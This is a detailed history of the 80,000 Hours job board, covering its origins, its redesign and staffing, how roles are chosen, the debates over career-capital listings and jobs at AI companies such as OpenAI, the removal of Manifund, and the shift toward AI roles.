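# The 80,000 Hours Job Board: History and Development

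## From occasional vacancy posts to a page of ten jobs, 2011–2017

80,000 Hours is a donor-funded nonprofit that gives free advice on careers with high social impact, and its job board is a list of publicly advertised vacancies that its staff select. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the organisation in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and could find no good advice on which careers did the most for the world. By 80,000 Hours' own account, they presented some early ideas in a lecture that February, and to their surprise several people in the audience decided to change their career plans completely, and several asked them to start an organisation. It ran as a part-time project until 2012, when it hired a full-time team. The name is the number of working hours in a typical career (40 years of 50 weeks, at 40 hours a week). 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism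 (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It developed within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that housed several of the movement's projects. At the end of 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the two were still one legal entity, though 80,000 Hours ran itself for most purposes.

80,000 Hours uses *career capital* to mean the skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials that help someone have more impact later. A *priority path* is a type of career that it recommends most strongly, such as AI safety research or AI policy. For years it measured its success by *plan changes*. A plan change meant that someone reported a change of career due at least partly to 80,000 Hours, and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then estimated the effect of the change, allowing for the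 chance that it would have happened anyway, and rated it. In 2016 the ratings were 0.1, 1 and 10. Staff added 100 and 1,000 at the end of 2017 and dropped 0.1 in 2018, according to notes to the next review (80,000 Hours, 2019). A pledge to give 10% of one's income to charity was a typical 1. A successful move into a priority path generally counted as 10 or more, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* (2019).

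### Advertising jobs without a board

For about six years 80,000 Hours published openings only occasionally, mostly when it or an organisation close to it wanted to hire. In July 2013 it published a long recruitment post, much of it about why its Oxford office was a good place to work. The post advertised a paid position as a careers analyst, internships of at least three months and volunteer places of eight to ten months. Readers could also suggest a role of their own. The post also listed openings at related organisations. CEA wanted a research fellow. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give 10% of their income to cost-effective charities, wanted three directors as well as volunteers and interns. Effective Animal Activism, a project that a former 80,000 Hours intern had spun off, wanted two interns.

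A follow-up, 80,000 Hours' *We're looking for a Director of Fundraising and a Finance Manager!* (2013), added two full-time jobs split between 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The starting salary was between £15,000 and £30,000, and neither job could be done remotely. These were ordinary hiring notices from an employer, not jobs picked as the best after comparison with vacancies elsewhere.

By October 2015 the format had shrunk to a list with a one-line introduction. 80,000 Hours' *New opportunities to work in effective altruism* listed 13 roles, all at CEA or one of its projects. Six were at CEA itself, ranging from office manager to director of US operations. Giving What We Can, the Global Priorities Project and Effective Altruism Outreach had two each, and 80,000 Hours was looking for a product engineer. Despite its general title, the post was prompted by a recruitment round at CEA,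 which 80,000 Hours called its parent organisation.

Anyone who wanted a wider view of vacancies had to piece it together from forums and newsletters. In November 2012 Pablo Stafforini had drafted a notice of CEA's vacancies for LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, when he learned that the charity evaluator GiveWell was hiring too, so he added GiveWell's notice and posted the combined list. The exchange is recorded in a thread on a utilitarian forum, where peterhurford (2012), in *All Your Favorite EA Orgs are Recruiting!*, thanked Stafforini and said that a reminder of jobs announced earlier could do no harm.

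Employers used the same channels. In a hiring round that was probably in early 2014, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked forum readers to pass its post on to anyone suitable. Two of the jobs were at 80,000 Hours, for a lead developer and a careers analyst. CEA also posted the notice on LessWrong, with a deadline of 21 February. Later that year, in *The Centre for Effective Altruism is hiring to fill five roles*, Wiblin (2014) offered $1,000 to anyone who introduced a new person whom CEA went on to hire, evidently because candidates were hard to find.

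The nearest thing to a regular job list was in the EA Newsletter, a monthly email that CEA produced with two partner groups. Its editors listed vacancies by organisation, including five at the Berlin office of Sentience Politics in June 2016. The issue of 6 April 2017, which went to 39,623 subscribers, had jobs at the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell, the food company Impossible Foods, OpenAI, the Humane League and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. This list was broader than what 80,000 Hours had offered in 2015, but a monthly email goes out of date quickly and includes little explanation of why a given job matters.

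### Why a list of specific jobs became useful

80,000 Hours had reason to care who filled such posts. 80,000 Hours' *annual review Dec 2016* (2016) lists 32 plan changes that staff had rated 10 over the previous two years, and 16 of them were people who had gone to work at EA organisations. Staff also thought that the two most senior people at CEA, trustees aside, would probably not have had their jobs without 80,000 Hours. If true, that is a real effect, but it also means that 80,000 Hours was counting recruits to its own parent organisation among its best results.

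80,000 Hours spent most of its effort in 2016 introducing new people to its ideas. Staff wrote a career guide of more than 20,000 words and gave a workshop to over 2,000 people. Plan changes rated 1 rose from 144 in 2015 to 653 in 2016, while those rated 10 rose only from 11 to 19. Staff concluded that the bottleneck came later, when interested readers had to turn a vague intention into a position. They called helping people through this stage "upgrading". In a preview of its plans for 2017, 80,000 Hours proposed mentors and specialist content for readers who wanted to work on AI risk, in policy or at EA organisations.

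The shift took some months. In February 2017 staff stopped giving workshops and went back to advising people one at a time. They had found that an appeal on a specialist page could attract very good candidates. The article on AI risk had about 3,000 unique views a month, and an offer of help at the end of it brought in one or two strong applicants a month. Staff were also beginning to think that a change rated 10 might be worth as much as 100 changes rated 1. If so, the weighted total they had been trying to triple would be a misleading target. In June they dropped it and aimed for 40 new changes rated 10 over the year. They had recorded 50 by the end of November.

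They also drew up their first explicit list of priority paths. They based it on a survey of leaders in the movement, the staff's analysis of what was holding back work on the most important problems, and a judgement about which paths they could most easily help people enter. The additions included AI safety policy and strategy, expertise on China, and research and policy on biological risks.

Once they had the list, the 80,000 Hours team described upgrading as a sequence of steps. They agreed on the paths, wrote articles and recorded podcasts about them, promoted these to existing readers, and invited people to apply for advice. An adviser then helped each person choose a path, introduced them to people who worked in it, and helped them find specific jobs and sources of funding. Specific vacancies came last, and only a few readers got that far with an adviser. In September 2017 the website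 had 162,640 unique visitors. Of these, 3,042 spent at least five minutes on an article about a problem or a career, 225 applied for advice, and the team advised 41. A public page could show vacancies to everyone else at little extra cost.

The board could also make 80,000 Hours' career advice clearer, although the organisation did not give this as a reason for building it. The career guide had urged young people to build career capital, and some engaged readers took this as a recommendation to go into consulting, software engineering or technology start-ups. By late 2017, staff thought these were rarely the best first step for someone focused on the organisation's top problems, and that most such people should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. Listing a few specific vacancies would have made that advice much harder to misread. But the team had also noticed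 that people gave its concrete suggestions too much weight and looked too little for options of their own, and a list of ten jobs could have encouraged this.

### The 2017 page and its first verdict

No launch announcement for the board has been found, but issues of the EA Newsletter suggest that it launched in April or the first days of May 2017. The 6 April issue still listed vacancies one by one. The 6 May issue replaced the whole list with a single line sending readers to "the 80,000 Hours jobs board", followed by links to job groups on Facebook and LinkedIn, and the 2 June issue did the same. On 20 June, *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community* (80000_Hours, 2017) included a "June update to our Job Board" among the organisation's recent work, so staff were already revising the page by then. The page could, however, have existed for a while before the newsletter linked to it.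 Who built it is also unknown, as the annual review has credits for several of the year's other projects but none for the board.

According to the review's three-sentence assessment, the board highlighted about ten especially promising jobs, had received over 70,000 views, and was bringing in several applications for one-on-one advice each week. But staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it, so they did not intend to invest more in it.

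The view count agrees with a later one. 80,000 Hours reported 235,906 views of the board up to the end of 2018, including 161,774 in 2018, which leaves 74,132 from before that year. If the page went up in April, that is roughly 9,000 views a month, a lot for a list of ten jobs. Both counts come from 80,000 Hours' own records, and someone who came back every month to look for new openings was counted each time.

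The applications for advice are harder to value. Several a week is a small share of the 225 that arrived in September, and the team accepted only about one applicant in five. But by reporting this number, staff showed that they were judging the board partly as a way to find people to advise. They believed at the time that online content could not produce a highly rated plan change without some contact in person.

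Staff were comparing it with another experiment in the same review. Peter McIntyre, one of the advisers, had spent three weeks looking for candidates for particular top jobs. Two people were hired and seven more got trials. Staff said this was better than they had expected and planned to do more of it. Nine of the year's plan changes rated 10 were also people who had joined EA organisations, and three of those nine had already been fairly involved in the movement when 80,000 Hours told them about a job that they then got. Telling the right person about the right vacancy therefore worked at least sometimes, but nobody had shown that a web page could do it without an adviser choosing the person.

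The lack of known cases was weak evidence against the board, though. It had existed for about eight months, and 80,000 Hours later estimated that it can easily take 6 to 24 months for someone to follow through on a change of plan and for staff to hear of it. Staff heard of such changes mainly through surveys and by following up with people they had advised, so someone who saw a vacancy on the board, applied on the employer's own site and got the job might never have told them. They would almost certainly have known about McIntyre's two placements. With seven full-time staff and visible results from advising, it was reasonable to put the time into advising, even though staff could measure its results and mostly could not measure the board's.

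80,000 Hours kept the page up, and it had grown to about 20 vacancies before its redesign in 2018. The organisation then listed more than 100 vacancies and changed its mind about the board's value.

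## Expansion into a curated board with its own staff, 2018–2021

80,000 Hours did not include the job board in its early 2018 list of projects it was likely to start. But later that year it reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that it had substantially redesigned the board and raised the number of vacancies from about 20 to over 100. Traffic had doubled since the first half of the year.

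By December staff were updating the board every two weeks and adding over 50 vacancies a month, as 80,000 Hours (2019) reported in notes to its review of the year. The board had over 20,000 views a month and was the fifth most viewed page on the site. It also had more than 5,000 vacancy clicks a month, which are clicks from a listing to the employer's own advertisement. These clicks are a better sign of interest than views, but they do not show whether the reader went on to apply.

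The growth seems to have come with the redesign. If traffic doubled at mid-year, the 2018 total implies about 9,000 views a month before the change, roughly the same as in 2017, and 18,000 after it. The whole website had about 1.6 million visitors, no more than the year before, so a bigger general audience cannot explain the rise. Views had only about doubled, though, while the number of vacancies had grown fivefold.

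### A change of mind with no stated reason

80,000 Hours gave no explicit reason, in the review or in the notes, for reversing its 2017 decision not to invest more in the board. Staff described two strategic shifts during 2018, making hiring a greater priority and deciding to keep the in-person team on advising and matchmaking, but did not count the board as a third. Perhaps the board was too small to need a justification, since the person running it worked half time, about 4% of a team that had grown to 12.6 full-time equivalents by December.

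A passage about the site's intended audience comes closest to giving a reason. 80,000 Hours most wanted to reach people aged about 25 to 35 who could soon contribute to research, management or policy on its top problems. Staff thought much of their advice was too simple for these people and too obviously aimed at students, and that the board, the podcast and headhunting suited them better. This is plausible, because an engineer who has already decided to work on AI safety has little use for an introductory article on job satisfaction but may well not know which organisations are hiring this month.

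A shortage of advisers may have mattered too, although 80,000 Hours did not make the connection. In 2018 the advisers had more good applicants than they could see, so 80,000 Hours closed applications for most of the year and started a waiting list. About 3,800 people joined it, and the team advised 217 people over the year. Extra applications for advising from the board were therefore of little use, but its list of vacancies could still help people who never got a call.

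### The first placements

At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours staff knew of no clear placements, meaning cases of someone getting a position they had found on the board. A year later, people had told them of placements at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the Oxford research group Centre for the Governance of AI, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on 80,000 Hours' priority problems. Several employers also said that a significant fraction of their applicants came from the board.

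80,000 Hours (2019) suggested that online content alone might now be enough to produce a plan change rated 10 or higher, contrary to what staff had believed in 2017. It was right to be cautious, since it did not report how many people were hired or whether they had also spoken to an adviser or joined a local EA group. Its readers already knew of all three employers, so some of those hired might have seen the same advertisement elsewhere. One of the employers that benefited, Open Philanthropy, had also supplied half the money in 80,000 Hours' 2017 fundraising round.

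A less encouraging table in the notes records what people with a plan change rated 10 considered the most important cause of the change. Of the 39 who answered in 2018, 21 named online research, 12 one-on-one advice and 1 the job board. None of the 42 who answered in 2017 named the board, nor did any of the 13 people with a change rated 100 in either year.

But most people reported a mixture of causes, and the table counts only the top one. They had typically dealt with 80,000 Hours for several years before making such a change, and would usually look at vacancies only near the end of that process. Someone who read about AI policy for two years, decided to go into it and then found an opening on the board could reasonably credit the articles. The table also likely undercounts the redesigned board's influence, because the board was only about half a year old and 80,000 Hours usually heard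 of plan changes after a delay. The table is decent evidence that the board rarely persuaded anyone to change direction, but poor evidence of how often it served its main purpose of telling people where to apply.

### From half a post to a small team

Maria Gutierrez, a longtime graphic designer for 80,000 Hours who had studied animation at New York University, increased her hours as job board manager to half time in 2018. She looked for vacancies and added the good ones to the board. For 2019, staff considered making the post full-time and increasing the number of jobs listed each month from about 100 to 200. They also wanted to add automatic email alerts tailored to each reader, by far the most requested feature. They were unsure whether any of this should take priority over the podcast or the new articles meant to replace the career guide.

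The published review made a firmer case for a full-time manager, who could list more jobs, promote them better, and use the board to find candidates for the headhunting service. The manager would report to Peter Hartree, the technical lead. By April 2019, 80,000 Hours had hired someone for the role on a 12-month contract, but it did not name the person.

A year later, one person still did most of the work on the board. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, published in April 2020, Todd described what the organisation could not cover so that other groups could fill the gaps. He wrote that the board's staff had reviewed 20,000 listings in 2019 and posted 1,000 of the most promising, or about 83 a month, compared with just over 50 at the end of 2018. He expected the board to publish between 1,000 and 3,000 in 2020.

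80,000 Hours put most of its effort on the board into finding jobs in its priority areas, such as AI, biological risks and global priorities research. It spent about 20% of the time on other problems, and the board listed a significant number of jobs in global health and in ending factory farming. A commenter, weeatquince, who had organised local EA groups, was disappointed that 80,000 Hours had become so focused on the long-term future, but welcomed the 20% and asked for more. Todd replied that broader coverage would take effort away from areas with far higher expected impact, and that about 14 staff already had six priority areas to cover.

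Limited staff time was also why 80,000 Hours asked people not to send in vacancies. In an undated reply on the forum, Maria (presumably Gutierrez), the board's manager, acknowledged that this could be frustrating but said it was a compromise to keep spending on the board at a level the team thought cost-effective. Anyone who found a good role could post it in a Facebook group for EA jobs.

In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours (2020) treated the board as one of its established programmes, alongside the website, the podcast and one-on-one work, and planned to increase the impact of them all in 2021. It also merged advising and headhunting into one team under Niel Bowerman, who had earlier specialised in advising people on AI policy. According to *Open position* (2022), 80,000 Hours' advertisement for someone to lead the job board, Bowerman also directed the board by early 2022. The technical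 lead had previously supervised it. A staff Curator now worked with an outsourced team, which helped to gather vacancies from hundreds of sources, and sent out a weekly email of new roles.

### How staff choose the roles

The fullest account of the selection process is in the board's 2026 FAQ, so some details may have been different in 2019. 80,000 Hours looks for roles in which someone could help solve one of its key problems or build the career capital to do so later, and many roles offer both.

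Staff find possible roles by regularly checking the vacancy pages of a list of organisations. They also hear of openings from experts, colleagues and the public, who can now send in links through a form. They then review each role and publish those that pass. If they already know the employer and the type of job, they normally look at the details for less than a minute. Otherwise, or if they are unsure about the role, they often take longer and sometimes ask an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field.

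Screening 20,000 listings at a minute each would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, so one person could have screened everything in 2019 and still had most of the year for other tasks. A minute is long enough to see what a job involves, where it is and how senior it is, but not to find out whether the team is any good. For familiar employers, staff therefore do much of the judging beforehand, when they decide which organisations' pages to check and which types of role to trust.

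Staff posted one in twenty of the listings they reviewed in 2019, but it is hard to tell from this rate how selective they were. A large employer's vacancy page can have hundreds of jobs unrelated to any of the problems 80,000 Hours focuses on, and rejecting those takes little judgment. Todd did not say how many of the 19,000 rejected listings were close calls.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that the board may have too few roles in problem areas its staff know less about, at new organisations they have not heard of, at large employers with more vacancies than they can go through, and outside the United States and Britain. The board includes a fair number of jobs that people can do from anywhere, but staff are less able to find and check vacancies in languages other than English. Todd mentioned the language problem in 2020 and encouraged EA groups in other countries to start their own lists. The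 board did have some roles in China at the time, because expertise on China was a priority path.

These gaps can overlap. For example, staff would find it hard to discover or assess a new charity in São Paulo that advertises in Portuguese. 80,000 Hours therefore asks readers to treat a job's absence from the board as neutral, and not to judge an area's importance by the number of roles listed in it.

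### Looking for a Head of Job Board

The 2022 advertisement offered a full-time job in London at about £72,000 a year for someone with five years' relevant experience. Applications were due by 27 February. The new head would set the board's strategy, decide what kinds of jobs it should list and which features to build, manage the Curator and hire more people. They would also talk to users and run experiments to learn how the board affected them and the wider world.

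The successful candidate would take over a much larger operation than the one Gutierrez had run half-time. More than 180,000 people used the board in 2021, and the weekly email went to over 100,000 subscribers. The board had risen from the site's sixth most common entry page in 2018 to its second, after the homepage, and users spent more time on it than on any other page.

Vacancy clicks grew by 32% in 2020 and 51% in 2021, to over 10,000 a month. That implies about 5,000 a month in 2019, roughly the same as at the end of 2018. These are round numbers, but they suggest that the longer list in 2019 did not by itself bring many more clicks.

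Most people used the board only lightly. Users spent about 670 hours a month browsing it, or some 8,000 hours a year, which averages less than three minutes for each of the 180,000 users over the whole of 2021. Short visits are not a sign of failure, since a list of vacancies is meant to send people elsewhere. But many users can have done little more than glance at the page, so the number of users is a weak guide to how many people the board helped.

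80,000 Hours planned to invest considerably more in the board and hoped that within a few years millions of people a year would find out about jobs through it. Even two million would have been about eleven times the number who did so in 2021. The entire 80,000 Hours website, including its articles and podcast, was then getting a little over one million visitors a year.

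## New search tools and disputes over what a listing means, 2022–2024

Kush became the new head of the job board, probably in 2022, since applications for the post had closed that February. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Kush replied to others as kush_kan and used the title "new product manager for the 80k job board", while others there called Kush the head of the board. Kush's manager was Niel Bowerman, the board's director.

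Conor Barnes had taken over the board by July 2024, when Barnes wrote on the forum as the person who ran it. The handover may have happened months earlier, since Barnes was already answering critics for the board at the start of the year. The board also had its own address by mid-2024, when forum users were linking to jobs.80000hours.org. The site's footer has a 2023 copyright notice, but that is weak evidence of when the site opened.

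### Search, alerts and an open spreadsheet

80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, the board's main search page, now offers the tailored email alerts that readers were asking for in 2018. Readers set filters and subscribe, then get an email each day that a new job matches. Few of the board's tools have a known launch date, and some of those described here may have arrived after 2024.

Readers can also filter by salary. The site converts hourly, weekly and monthly pay into annual figures, and other currencies into US dollars. Excluding jobs with no stated salary also hides grants and awards, because these are one-off payments. Readers can save jobs they like, hide those they have ruled out, and switch to a compact view that fits more jobs on the screen.

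The search box tolerates typing errors. Double quotation marks restrict a search to an exact word or phrase, and a minus sign before a word, as in "-policy", removes every job whose entry contains that word. 80,000 Hours also uses language models to condense employers' job descriptions into bullet points.

The most unusual tool is a public copy of the whole list in Airtable, an online spreadsheet that anyone can filter or build on. While Kush was head, some volunteers used it to make a version of the board for software developers, because they had found that a search for "engineering" returned 170 jobs, about three quarters of which had nothing to do with software.

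The volunteers filtered the data by "software" and "developer" and made a few other adjustments, which took them an hour or two. They later hid anything more than a year old by default and added a button for reporting missing information, such as a position that had already closed. Someone looking for a first job in software engineering commented that the filter made suitable openings much quicker to find. A filter like this depends on employers' wording, so it could miss a "research engineer" job that mostly involved writing code. But it was quick to build for one profession, and the board's own staff did not have to do the work.

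The data did not include the reason for choosing each role, so the volunteers could not use the spreadsheet to separate jobs that would do a lot of good straight away from jobs that staff had listed mainly for career capital.

### Impact or career capital?

Yonatan Cale wrote a forum post about this gap. Cale had always thought the board was a list of high-impact jobs, but had recently learned that it also included stepping stones, with no way to tell which was which. Cale described this in a Twitter poll and asked people whether they had known and whether it mattered. Of 140 voters, 55% said they had not known and thought it was important. The other three answers got about 15% each, which suggests that roughly 70% had not known.

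The voters were people who happened to see the poll and chose to respond, and its wording presented the situation as a discovery, so the percentages are weak evidence about the board's users in general. The votes do show that dozens of people close to the movement had misunderstood the board, even though a large heading on the page stated that some roles addressed pressing problems directly while others might help to build career capital. The heading did not show which description applied to a particular job.

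The confusion matters most for people in mid-career. A recent graduate loses little by taking a job for the training, but someone with ten years' experience who wants to start having an impact could give up a better option to take it. Cale also worried about employers that might do harm. 80,000 Hours said it sometimes listed jobs at such places because a new employee could learn a lot there or improve the organisation from the inside. But the advertisement did not mention this, so someone could take the job and just help the employer carry out its existing plans. Many users had found the board through search engines and marketing, and Cale doubted that they were the right people to reform an organisation. Cale accepted that taking a harmful job might sometimes be justified, but objected to sending other people into one without telling them.

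Bowerman had already said that staff could not feasibly guess how much they had listed each role for impact or for career capital. Kush explained that very few roles were purely one or the other. All the jobs that staff considered most impactful were also excellent for career capital, and a very good person could achieve a lot even in a job that was mostly a stepping stone.

This is a good reason not to publish two separate scores, but it does not rule out a simpler label. Even if staff cannot divide a job's value into two parts, they might still know that they would not have listed it without the career capital.

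Kush accepted that the board had communicated badly and listed five changes, some of them already under way:

- a visual marker for organisations that 80,000 Hours most recommended, which would also work as a filter
- a fuller explanation in the FAQ of why staff list roles
- a new tagline for the board
- a link from each listing to the forum's page about the employer
- a feedback form on the homepage, with anonymous messages going to a channel that all 80,000 Hours staff could see

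Cale welcomed the plans but thought the forum links would not solve the problem of harmful employers, because there was still no obvious place to say that an organisation was doing harm or to check whether anyone else had said so. Cale had suggested allowing public comments on listings, since staff could forget or overlook a private message, but Kush did not promise to add them.

On 11 September 2023 Cale added a note to the post saying that changes to the board had mostly resolved the criticism. Cale did not name the changes, but the most important was probably the "Career development" tag, which was in use by July 2024. The tag let staff mark the clearest stepping stones without scoring every role, and readers can now exclude jobs that have it.

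The tag does not cover every job that builds career capital, which according to the FAQ is also a primary benefit of entry-level and junior jobs that deal directly with a problem. This became more important in July 2026, when 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that in global health, animal welfare and climate change, the board would keep only early-career roles. Staff now valued these jobs mainly for skills that people could later use in AI work, and acknowledged that the employers saw them differently. They promised to make this clearer on the board.

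On 20 August 2026 Cale added another note saying that the board seemed misleading again. Cale gave no details, so the link with the July decision is a guess. Barnes replied that the distinction was not hidden, since the relevant listings had the tag and both the FAQ and the menu of problem areas explained it. That is a fair answer for tagged jobs, but it is less convincing for an untagged junior job at a malaria charity, because few applicants would guess that the job was listed largely as preparation for work on AI.

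### Jobs at AI companies

The argument over AI companies was more heated, because critics thought some of the listings could contribute to a catastrophe. In spring 2023, a forum user called Remmelt wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about jobs at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic. The board listed these jobs under AI safety, but several seemed to have little to do with it. One OpenAI job involved supporting the company's Mac computers and office network, and one at Anthropic was for a product manager who would quickly build prototypes of new services. Remmelt thought such hires would mainly help the companies grow, and that their safety teams made them look more careful than they were.

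Staff removed one software engineering job because it looked more focused on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) than when they had first listed it. Remmelt published the complaint about nine months later, in early 2024. The board still described its jobs as "handpicked", and a button took readers straight to the employer's advertisement. Remmelt guessed that more than half of these readers knew little about the case against working there.

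Benjamin Hilton, who had written 80,000 Hours' article on whether to work at a leading AI company, replied that technical safety research at these companies was not harmful on balance. He also defended listing jobs outside safety, mainly because they could be the best career step for some readers. The article described the companies as high-performing and fast-growing, with excellent reputations, so employees could learn a lot and make useful contacts. Remmelt answered that this benefited a few people's careers while giving the companies skilled staff who helped them expand.

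Hilton's case depended partly on people reading the article, which urged them to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Barnes then disclosed that the board's descriptions of the leading AI companies had linked to the article from its publication in June 2023 until a few weeks earlier, when staff accidentally deleted the links without noticing. Staff restored the links and removed a listing for a prompt engineer and librarian at Anthropic, a job they now thought fell below the board's standard. Remmelt had been right, at least for those weeks, that readers could go from a listing to an application without seeing a warning.

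Other forum users discussed whether safety staff could achieve anything at these companies. One argued that even a safety researcher with no real power could learn what a company was doing, make colleagues take the risks more seriously, and blow the whistle if the company behaved recklessly. Remmelt agreed that whistleblowing could make the work worthwhile, but asked when safety staff would start to resist if they were not already doing so.

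### The call to remove OpenAI

In July 2024 another forum user, Raemon, asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. The post followed a series of resignations and news stories about the company. Raemon said that OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it then had, but had given the team far less and then disbanded it. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Raemon also cited agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company, and a former board member's account of being misled by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

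Raemon accepted that some people might do good work at OpenAI, but they would need a clear plan and the skill to keep their own judgement while working closely with the company's leaders, which a job board cannot select for. Raemon did not object to 80,000 Hours publishing long articles on the decision, but was less sure about removing information security jobs.

In *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative and said that the job board's staff had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing a catastrophe. They had previously listed some OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety. Since the news stories a month earlier, they had listed only information security and direct safety roles, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

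The argument for the security jobs is stronger than the one for the safety jobs because it does not require trusting OpenAI's motives. Even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and Barnes thought the world was safer if the models did not leak. The argument for the safety jobs depends on whether the work is what OpenAI says it is. Raemon estimated a 60% chance that one advertised "alignment" post was actually capabilities work, and asked how 80,000 Hours would know.

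Barnes replied that staff already rejected some supposed safety jobs at OpenAI, and increasingly judged jobs there by the team. Barnes did not expect the company's descriptions of its teams to be plain lies, but would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or whose stated aim became less focused on safety. These tests are useful but slow, and someone could accept a job many months before a team failed them. Raemon also pointed out that a description could mislead without being a lie, since people at OpenAI might sincerely call something alignment research even if it did little to make advanced AI safe.

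### Does a listing endorse the employer?

Barnes also said that staff did not see the board as endorsing organisations. The FAQ now states that a listing means 80,000 Hours endorses the role, and does not imply that the employer's other jobs are promising or that its mission is good. It argues that people in a large organisation do very different things, some good and some bad, and that governments and large technology companies matter too much to several of the world's biggest problems for socially minded people to avoid them all. It also warns that working for a harmful employer can change someone's values, and says that it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good.

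One forum user defended the distinction, arguing that an organisation could do great harm while the right person in the right job there did a lot of good. Several others thought readers would miss the distinction. People know 80,000 Hours for advice on doing good, and it does think well of many of the employers on the board, so a casual visitor will assume that it thinks well of the rest. This could affect how people behave once hired, because someone who believes in a company's mission will try to advance it, while someone who took the job despite the mission will be more careful.

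Another critic questioned who would benefit from the listings, arguing that OpenAI was already the most famous AI company in the world and that anyone who needed a job board to discover it was unlikely to contribute much to safety. The listings might therefore mainly reassure people who had doubts about applying. This argument is persuasive for AI researchers, but less so for a security engineer at a bank, who has heard of OpenAI but may never have considered that protecting its models could matter.

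Critics suggested several remedies short of removal. One proposed splitting the board into a section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a longer list of any job that might do good. Another user compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which has to be willing to publish bad ratings, and drafted a description that likened joining OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to try to make its products less harmful.

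80,000 Hours changed the wording. Before the dispute, the board called OpenAI a "leading" AI company, linked to the article on working at such companies, and mentioned news stories about OpenAI's safety work. On 5 July, 80,000 Hours added that it recommended specific jobs there and not necessarily others. Raemon called this version an improvement but still inadequate, and another user could not find the disclaimer. About a month after the July change, Barnes reported a further revision, which replaced "leading" with "frontier", as Raemon had proposed, and linked to concerns about the company.

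Nobody in the discussion knew how many readers saw a listing as an endorsement. The person who proposed splitting the board said a survey result below 10% would be surprising and would make the existing approach look better. The closest evidence is Cale's poll, which asked about career capital instead. But it found that people had missed a statement in large type at the top of the page, which is a reason to doubt that many would notice a sentence in an employer's description.

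The policy on AI companies became stricter. In a later exchange, Barnes said that the board did not post capabilities jobs at the frontier companies, a change from Hilton's defence of non-safety roles. The board also would not list a job that staff thought harmful on balance in the hope that a reader would do less damage than someone else, because that was too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. Staff might list a job in which the average new employee would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, though Barnes could not immediately think of an example. Geoffrey Miller, a critic in that exchange, thought it impossible to keep superhuman AI reliably under control and concluded that safety research at these companies only gave people false confidence, an objection that choosing jobs more carefully would not answer.

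The board has continued to list OpenAI. Its undated page on the company, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, mentions models released in April 2025 and shows 30 open roles in safety, policy and security. The page is far blunter than the 2024 text, with staff saying they "do not recommend almost any roles" there. They make an exception because OpenAI might create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, within a decade, which could make safety and security work there extremely important. Listing policy roles is odd, since staff say they are confident in recommending only safety and security jobs, and Barnes had not mentioned policy in 2024.

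### The removal of Manifund

Barnes treated a much smaller organisation more severely in September 2026. Manifund matches charitable projects with donors. On 11 September, Chen and Carol (2026) announced in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that it had hired Ellison, who had been working there under the pseudonym "Carol". Ellison had run Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. FTX had been a major funder of effective altruism before it collapsed in 2022. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that Ellison had admitted her faults and deserved a chance to contribute again.

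Barnes later wrote on the forum that the board had taken down Manifund's opportunities "on reading the news", without announcing it. Barnes did not say what the news was, but it was almost certainly Ellison's appointment. The comment was a reply to someone who seemed to think that many people in the movement still considered Manifund usable. Barnes suspected that most EA organisations had quietly decided against working with it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did so publicly. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wrote that Manifund had not earned the community's trust and would get no platform through CEA's programmes, such as recruiting booths at events (Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). Austin Chen replied that CEA's actions were entirely reasonable.

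The removal is hard to reconcile with the rule that a listing endorses only the role. Barnes gave no sign of having assessed Manifund's vacancies one by one, as staff had done with OpenAI's, and seems to have removed them because of a decision their employer made. A possible defence is that a security engineer at OpenAI might protect a dangerous technology whatever the company's leaders are like, whereas a job at an organisation with about two full-time staff is worth little unless the organisation is sound. But Barnes did not make that argument, and the decision looks more like a judgement about whom 80,000 Hours wanted to be associated with.

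Doing it quietly also made it less useful to job seekers. 80,000 Hours tells readers to treat a job's absence from the board as neutral, so someone who followed that advice would have had no reason to think staff had lost confidence in Manifund.

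## The turn to AI roles and the record of results, 2025–2026

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that staff thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were in place. In early 2026 staff changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because they now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

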